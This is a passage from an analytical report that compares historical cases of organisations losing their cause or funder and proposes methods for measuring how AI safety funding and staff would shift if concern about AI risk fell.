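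MacArthur's exit hurt the field, though accounts differ on how much. Toma (2022) expected a funding gap of about $5m a year from 2024, after allowing for new funders such as Longview Philanthropy, which also supports AI safety. She thought filling the gap would still leave the field badly underfunded. Some organisations cut staff. In 2024, Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reported that nuclear groups were having more trouble than those in the other fields MacArthur was leaving, because they had few other funders to approach. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* found that many of the field's core organisations had made progress in raising new money.

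The foundation's own staff had an easier time. Its list of people connected with the nuclear programme includes one officer with a title in its climate programme and another with a title in its fellowship programme. A foundation that works on many subjects can keep its staff when it drops a subject, but a specialist group that depends on its grants cannot.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Was the danger gone? | Who controlled the income? | Nearest related problem | What happened |
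|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio charity | Yes, in the United States | The charity, through public appeals | Other childhood illness | It lost support, then recovered |
| Asteroid searches | Largely, for the biggest asteroids | Congress and the White House | Smaller asteroids | The budget grew about fortyfold in ten years |
| The Oil Drum | No, but many people doubted it | Its board, which relied on volunteers | Other energy questions | It closed, and some writers carried on alone |
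| Nuclear groups | No | A few foundations | Safety of nuclear power | They lost a major funder |

How far the danger fell doesn't explain these outcomes. It fell most for polio and large asteroids, yet the polio charity survived and the asteroid programme grew. The Oil Drum closed while its members were still arguing about whether they had been wrong, and the nuclear groups lost funding as the nuclear danger grew.

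A clear success can help an organisation change course. In April 1955, everyone at the polio charity knew that the old job was nearly done, and the public knew that the charity had paid for the vaccine trial. Changing course is harder when the danger is only in doubt, because members who still believe in it see no reason to change, and those who have stopped believing leave one at a time.

Concern about AI would probably fade in this second way, because no single trial could prove that advanced AI is safe. Only some people would lower their estimates of the risk, as happened when worried forecasters and sceptics debated in 2023. The field might then lose newcomers first and tired veterans later, as The Oil Drum did. It would probably shrink more slowly than The Oil Drum, since most of its staff have salaries and the site's bloggers did not.

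Who controlled an organisation's income mattered at least as much as the level of danger. No single funder could close the polio charity, but it had to persuade millions of donors to accept its new cause, and at first many did not. The nuclear groups had no chance to win over donors in this way, because the board of one foundation, MacArthur, decided to end their funding. AI safety organisations that depend on Coefficient Giving are in a similar position, although MacArthur's three years of final grants suggest that a large funder may give its grantees time to adjust.

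NASA's budget depended on politicians who had their own reasons to support the work, including plans for astronaut travel and perhaps jobs in Maryland. Some AI safety work also has such supporters. The renamed AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States test whether models can be used in cyberattacks and weapons, which governments would want to know even if they never worried about losing control of AI.

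People's skills influenced what they worked on next. The astronomers looked for smaller asteroids, the polio charity kept raising money for children's health, and the oil bloggers kept writing about energy. O'Connor had called mental health the country's greatest problem, but his charity chose a cause closer to its old one. This fits the evidence that scientists find it hard to change subject, and it suggests that AI safety organisations would also stay close to their old work.

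These histories are less useful for predicting what the largest donors would do. The polio charity had to build a new programme, and Congress was not choosing between funding asteroid work and funding malaria prevention. Coefficient Giving already funds both AI safety and malaria prevention, so it could move money between them without building a new programme.

### The organisations that left no records

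Organisations that survive leave more records than those that close, and often write those records themselves. The March of Dimes' own timeline goes from the polio vaccine in 1955 to its work on birth defects in 1958 without mentioning the donors and volunteers it lost. If another polio charity had tried a new cause in 1958 and gone bankrupt, hardly anyone would know about it.

The Oil Drum, a peak-oil site, is unusual because its records survived after it closed. Its board chose to keep the site online as an archive. Most of the smaller blogs left much less behind, and the former co-editor could name several of them only from memory. In the nuclear field, MacArthur's evaluators could not ask organisations that had already shut down about their progress in finding new funders. The organisations that remained had a reason to speak well of a foundation that might fund them again.

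This bias makes successful changes of direction look more common than they are. Four cases chosen for their differences also can't show how often organisations adapt. The histories follow organisations, so they miss much of what individuals did. If a volunteer left the March of Dimes in 1958 to raise money for cancer research, the charity's records would show only that it had lost a volunteer.

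## How a reallocation could be measured

AI safety's records show grants and rough staff numbers but, like those of the March of Dimes, seldom show where people or money went next. To detect a response to lower concern, a researcher would need to know what people believed, what they did before and after their beliefs changed, and what similar people did whose beliefs stayed the same.

### The elasticity of allocation

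An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. Here it is

elasticity = percentage change in AI's share of resources ÷ percentage change in the risk estimate

Suppose a funder's risk estimate falls by a third, from 15% to 10%, and AI's share of its grants then falls by a tenth, from 60% to 54%. The elasticity is 10 ÷ 33.3, or 0.3. It would be 0 if the share had not moved, and 1 if the share had also fallen by a third, to 40%.

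The earlier allocation model gives a benchmark. With η = 1, the ratio of AI money to other money should fall in proportion to the risk estimate, from 60:40 to 40:40. AI's share would drop from 60% to 50%, an elasticity of 0.5. The funder in the example moved six percentage points of its budget, compared with ten under the model.

The benchmark depends on the share of money the funder initially gives to AI. Under the same model, a funder that gave 95% to AI would cut that share only to about 93%, an elasticity of 0.07. A funder that supports only AI will always have an elasticity of 0, even if its staff stop worrying and halve the budget. A comparison of funders should therefore include total spending and the ratio of AI to other spending, as well as the share.

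The elasticity also depends on whether it is calculated from the mean or the median. In the Harvard polls by Kestin and Soares, the mean risk estimate rose by 13%, but the median rose by 40%, from 50% to 70%. An elasticity calculated from the mean would be about three times as large as one calculated from the median.

### Departures that growth conceals

A headcount shows a field's net growth but not how many people left. If a field starts the year with 1,000 people, 100 leave and 300 join, the headcount rises by 20% to 1,200, even though a tenth of the original staff have gone. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found 489 full-time equivalents at 45 non-technical organisations, and that total would be the same whether nobody had left in the past year or newcomers had replaced half the staff.

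The 100 departures alone are not evidence of lower concern. If 80 people leave in an ordinary year, only 20 need explaining. Where people went also matters. If 60 of the 100 took ordinary jobs, 25 moved to other AI problems and 15 to other causes, other causes gained 15 people, or 1.5% of the original staff.

Lower concern could also keep people from joining the field. If 300 people joined but 500 would have otherwise, a list of departures would not include the 200 who never joined.

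### Four designs

| Design | Data needed | Comparison group | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the same researchers for years | Their risk estimates, jobs and working hours, recorded at least yearly | Colleagues whose estimates stayed the same | Whether the change of belief caused the change of job |
| Track grants before and after a shock to belief | Dated grants for all of a funder's causes, and its risk estimates | Similar funders whose estimates stayed the same | The effect of belief alone, if budgets or politics changed too |
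| Ask people to divide a budget under random risk estimates | Their answers, and their own risk estimates beforehand | People who received a different estimate | What they would do with a real budget or career |
| Have funders publish plans in advance | Planned budgets at several risk estimates, then later estimates and grants | The same funder's plan for an unchanged estimate | How funders without published plans would behave |

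A study could repeatedly ask the same researchers what they expect of AI and track where they work. The Forecasting Research Institute already does the first part with a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart about how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by 0.2 levels. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Some people therefore came to expect less of AI even as the experts' average rose, and a study of reallocation would track whether they changed jobs.

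Surveys that recruit new people each time can't identify these individuals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that its large 2023 survey of researchers went to more than three times as many people as the 2022 survey, and to a wider range of specialists. A difference in results between the two years could therefore reflect who answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking a consistent panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

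Even a good panel might be too small. If 11% of a panel of 500 AI safety staff became less concerned, that group would have only 55 people. If 15% of them left in a year, compared with a normal rate of 10%, there would be about eight departures instead of five or six, a difference that could easily be chance. People who leave the field may also stop answering surveys, so the researchers would have to look up the later jobs of everyone who had joined the panel.

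Open Philanthropy's public list gave each grant a date, an amount and the funder's own label for the cause, so a researcher can calculate AI's share of the listed grants for any period. The researcher can then subtract the change in AI's share at similar funders whose concern did not fall. If the share falls from 60% to 54% at a funder that became less worried, and rises from 50% to 52% at the others, the estimated effect is a fall of eight percentage points. This assumes that the shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

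The change of belief is harder to date, because funders seldom publish their risk estimates. Some forecasters update theirs publicly. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines than before, for example, but a funder may not share a forecaster's views. Ideally, some discovery would lower concern on a known date and change nothing else, much as a retraction lowers the value of a line of research. A crash in AI shares would be a poor substitute, because it would also shrink donors' budgets. New commitments would be a better measure than payments, because a three-year grant keeps paying out long after the funder has changed its mind.

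**Random risk estimates.** Myers, who estimated how much money scientists want for changing topic, has also used a survey to study choices that funders rarely offer. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 American professors to imagine an unexpected grant. A computer randomly set its size, from $100,000 to $2m, and its length, from two to ten years. Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five, such as taking more risks or pursuing projects less related to their current work. Because the terms were random, any systematic difference in answers between grants came from those terms, not from the kind of professor who seeks large grants.

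Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% changed professors' chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Larger grants made them slightly more likely to expand existing projects and, if anything, less likely to start work in new directions.

An AI version could ask people to divide $100m between AI safety, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare. Its scenarios could use realistic figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. The experts attributed about 67% of all such risk to AI in the rapid case and 30% in the slow one. A funder that divided its spending on catastrophes in proportion to risk would show an elasticity of about 0.7 between the rapid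 case and the slow one, and respondents' answers could be compared with that figure.

Asking people to divide a fixed budget would measure reallocation better than asking whether AI risk is a priority. At the talk that Kestin and Soares studied, agreement that it should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because almost everyone already agreed. But in pilot tests, professors struggled to say what percentage of a grant they would spend on each item, so Myers and Tham let them answer "none", "some" or "a lot", and scored these as 0, 1 and 2. Someone who would spend "a lot" on AI safety, "some" on two other causes and "none" on a fourth would have an AI share of 2/4, or 50%. Grantmakers could probably manage percentages, but researchers dividing their own working time might find the simpler scale easier.

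Myers and Tham also described two grants of different lengths and asked professors how large the longer one would have to be for them to like both equally. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. The same method could measure how strongly AI safety researchers prefer to stay in their field. A survey could describe a biosecurity job with a randomly varied salary and ask at what estimate of AI risk they would be equally happy in that job and their present one.

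Only 3.3% of the professors Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey. To check for bias, they had randomly varied the rewards and reminders, which raised completion from about 1.9% to 4.5%. They found little sign that people who needed more encouragement to respond had different preferences. Self-reported salaries also mostly matched public records. But their population was very large, and the same response rate among the 1,100 people McAleese counted in AI safety would yield 36 responses.

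Telling someone to assume a 2% risk doesn't make them believe it. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, describe a method that changes actual beliefs. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different pieces of true information, measure what each group then believes, and compare how they behave. With two groups,

elasticity = difference in log AI share ÷ difference in log risk estimate

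Suppose one group reads a sceptical forecast and ends with a typical estimate of AI risk of 8%, while the other reads a worried forecast and ends at 12%. If the groups give AI 50% and 54% of the budget, the elasticity of AI's budget share with respect to estimated risk is about 0.19. Both groups should receive information, because reading about AI could itself affect their answers.

The sceptical forecast might also persuade readers that AI is decades away or that safety work is futile. The survey has to measure these beliefs too, because otherwise their effects would be counted as effects of the risk estimate. Some participants may also answer in ways they think will please the researchers. To reduce this problem and to test whether the effect lasts, Haaland and colleagues recommend a second survey some weeks later that looks unrelated to the first. In one experiment on the chance of a recession,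 people initially moved their estimates about 32% of the way towards a professional forecast, but two weeks later their estimates had moved 13% of the way.

Behaviour usually changes less than belief, so these experiments need many participants. Haaland and colleagues suggest at least 700 per group, or 1,000 if 30% are likely to miss the follow-up. Two groups of 700 would be more people than McAleese counted in the AI safety field, so the study would have to recruit donors, students or members of effective altruism, whose answers might not match those of people who work in the field.

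Real money would make the answers more believable. According to Nature (2024), Myers and Tham acknowledged that awarding actual grants would have been the most reliable test, but it was not feasible. A cheaper option is to give each participant a small sum to divide between charities.

A funder could publish a plan to give AI 60% of its budget if it estimated the risk at 15%, 54% at 10% and 40% at 5%. Anyone could then calculate its intended elasticity before its beliefs changed, and later check whether it kept to the plan. The Future Fund published thresholds for its prizes but no corresponding budgets. In a similar exercise with forecasts, METR, which evaluates AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would predict after several hypothetical test results (METR 2025).

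A funder's spending can differ from its plans even when nobody's beliefs change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14m to $28m but recommended $63m, according to Manifund. One part of the round, expected to distribute $2m to $4m, grew to $31m and became the largest. A researcher would need to know how much a funder's spending normally differs from its plans before attributing a difference to lower concern. Publishing a schedule could also invite lobbying, since grantees would know which estimate their funding depended on.

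### Sources of error

A person's job can change their beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, whereas people in safety jobs discuss those ideas every day. New colleagues may make someone who joins a safety group more worried, and that worry may fade once they leave. Recording beliefs before a move helps, but people may adjust their beliefs to justify a decision they have already made. Researchers could also study people who lost their jobs because a funder collapsed. If their risk estimates fall afterwards, their jobs were probably keeping those estimates high.

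When a line of research changes its name, the people working on it can appear to have left. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists no separate event for reward modelling after 2017, although the work continued as part of learning from human feedback. Anyone measuring a reallocation can avoid this error by following the same people and reading their work, rather than searching for the same terms each year.

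One large funder can determine whether total funding rises or falls, so a study should show each funder's results separately. Coefficient Giving accounts for 54% of the money expected in 2026. If it cut its AI grants by 20% while every other funder raised theirs by 10%, the total would fall by about 6%. The two Coefficient Giving funds that Manifund tracks made 232 grants in 2025, but these are not 232 independent pieces of evidence, because one change of strategy could affect them all.

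Public lists omit some of the largest grants. Coefficient Giving's database leaves out its grants to Redwood Research, Tsimerman's institute and Resolution, which together are worth more than $240m, about as much as the database lists for its main AI fund in 2026. Listed totals also change later. The 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's general catastrophic risks fund fell from $97m to $85m in two weeks, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded total for 2026 more than doubled in two weeks as older grants were added. Researchers should save dated copies of the lists and wait at least a year before treating a drop as real.

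Automated classification adds its own errors. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, analysed more than 100,000 AI papers and found that language models struggled to assign topics consistently. They instead grouped papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and used a model only to name the groups. Keyword choices can also differ between conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, note that authors at one conference tend to name their task, while authors at another name their method. A researcher who submits similar work to a different conference could therefore seem to have changed subject.

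Small classification errors matter because only about 6% of the 2025 papers that Silva and Oduro classified were safety papers. If the share of other papers mislabeled as safety rose by one percentage point, the count would gain about 190 false safety papers, enough to hide a 15% fall in the real number. To catch this, people who don't know the publication dates should check the labels on a random sample of papers from every year.

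### A study that existing data would allow

No dataset records a large fall in concern among funders, but researchers could use the collapse of FTX to study what people do when their funding disappears. Anyone can download Trace, Manifund's grants database, which includes the FTX fund's archived grant list and records from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds. Data on jobs is available from AI Watch, an open database of people and organisations in AI safety, and its sister site, Org Watch, which covers positions elsewhere.

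The study would begin with every individual and small team the Future Fund supported for AI safety work in 2022. Trace relies mostly on AI to label causes, so two people should read each grant description and settle disagreements before looking at what the recipient did next. The comparison group would be people who received AI safety grants of similar size that year from funders that kept operating. The release of ChatGPT affected both groups, so comparing them should remove most of its effect.

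The researchers would then use the job databases, later grants, publications and public profiles to record what each person was doing at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. They would put each person in one of five categories: AI safety, another AI problem, another cause, an ordinary job, or unknown. For those who still published, pivot size would measure how far their work had moved. Because people who leave AI safety are harder to find, the researchers would calculate the results twice, once assuming that everyone in the unknown category had stayed and once assuming that they had all left.

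Suppose each group has 100 people, and 25 of the Future Fund's grantees have left AI safety by the end of 2025, compared with 15 of the others. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. A difference of 20 points would be well outside that margin. Even if the difference were small, the destinations of those who left would show whether any had gone to biosecurity or global health.

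This study would measure how often losing funding leads people to change jobs. An experiment or a published plan would be needed to show how changed beliefs affect funding. If the elasticity were 0.3, lowering the risk estimate by a third would cut AI's share of funding by a tenth. If a tenth of grantees lost their funding as a result, and a tenth of those left because of it, there would be one extra departure for every 100 grantees. The true figure could be higher, because donors who had become less concerned would replace funding for fewer grantees than donors did after FTX failed.
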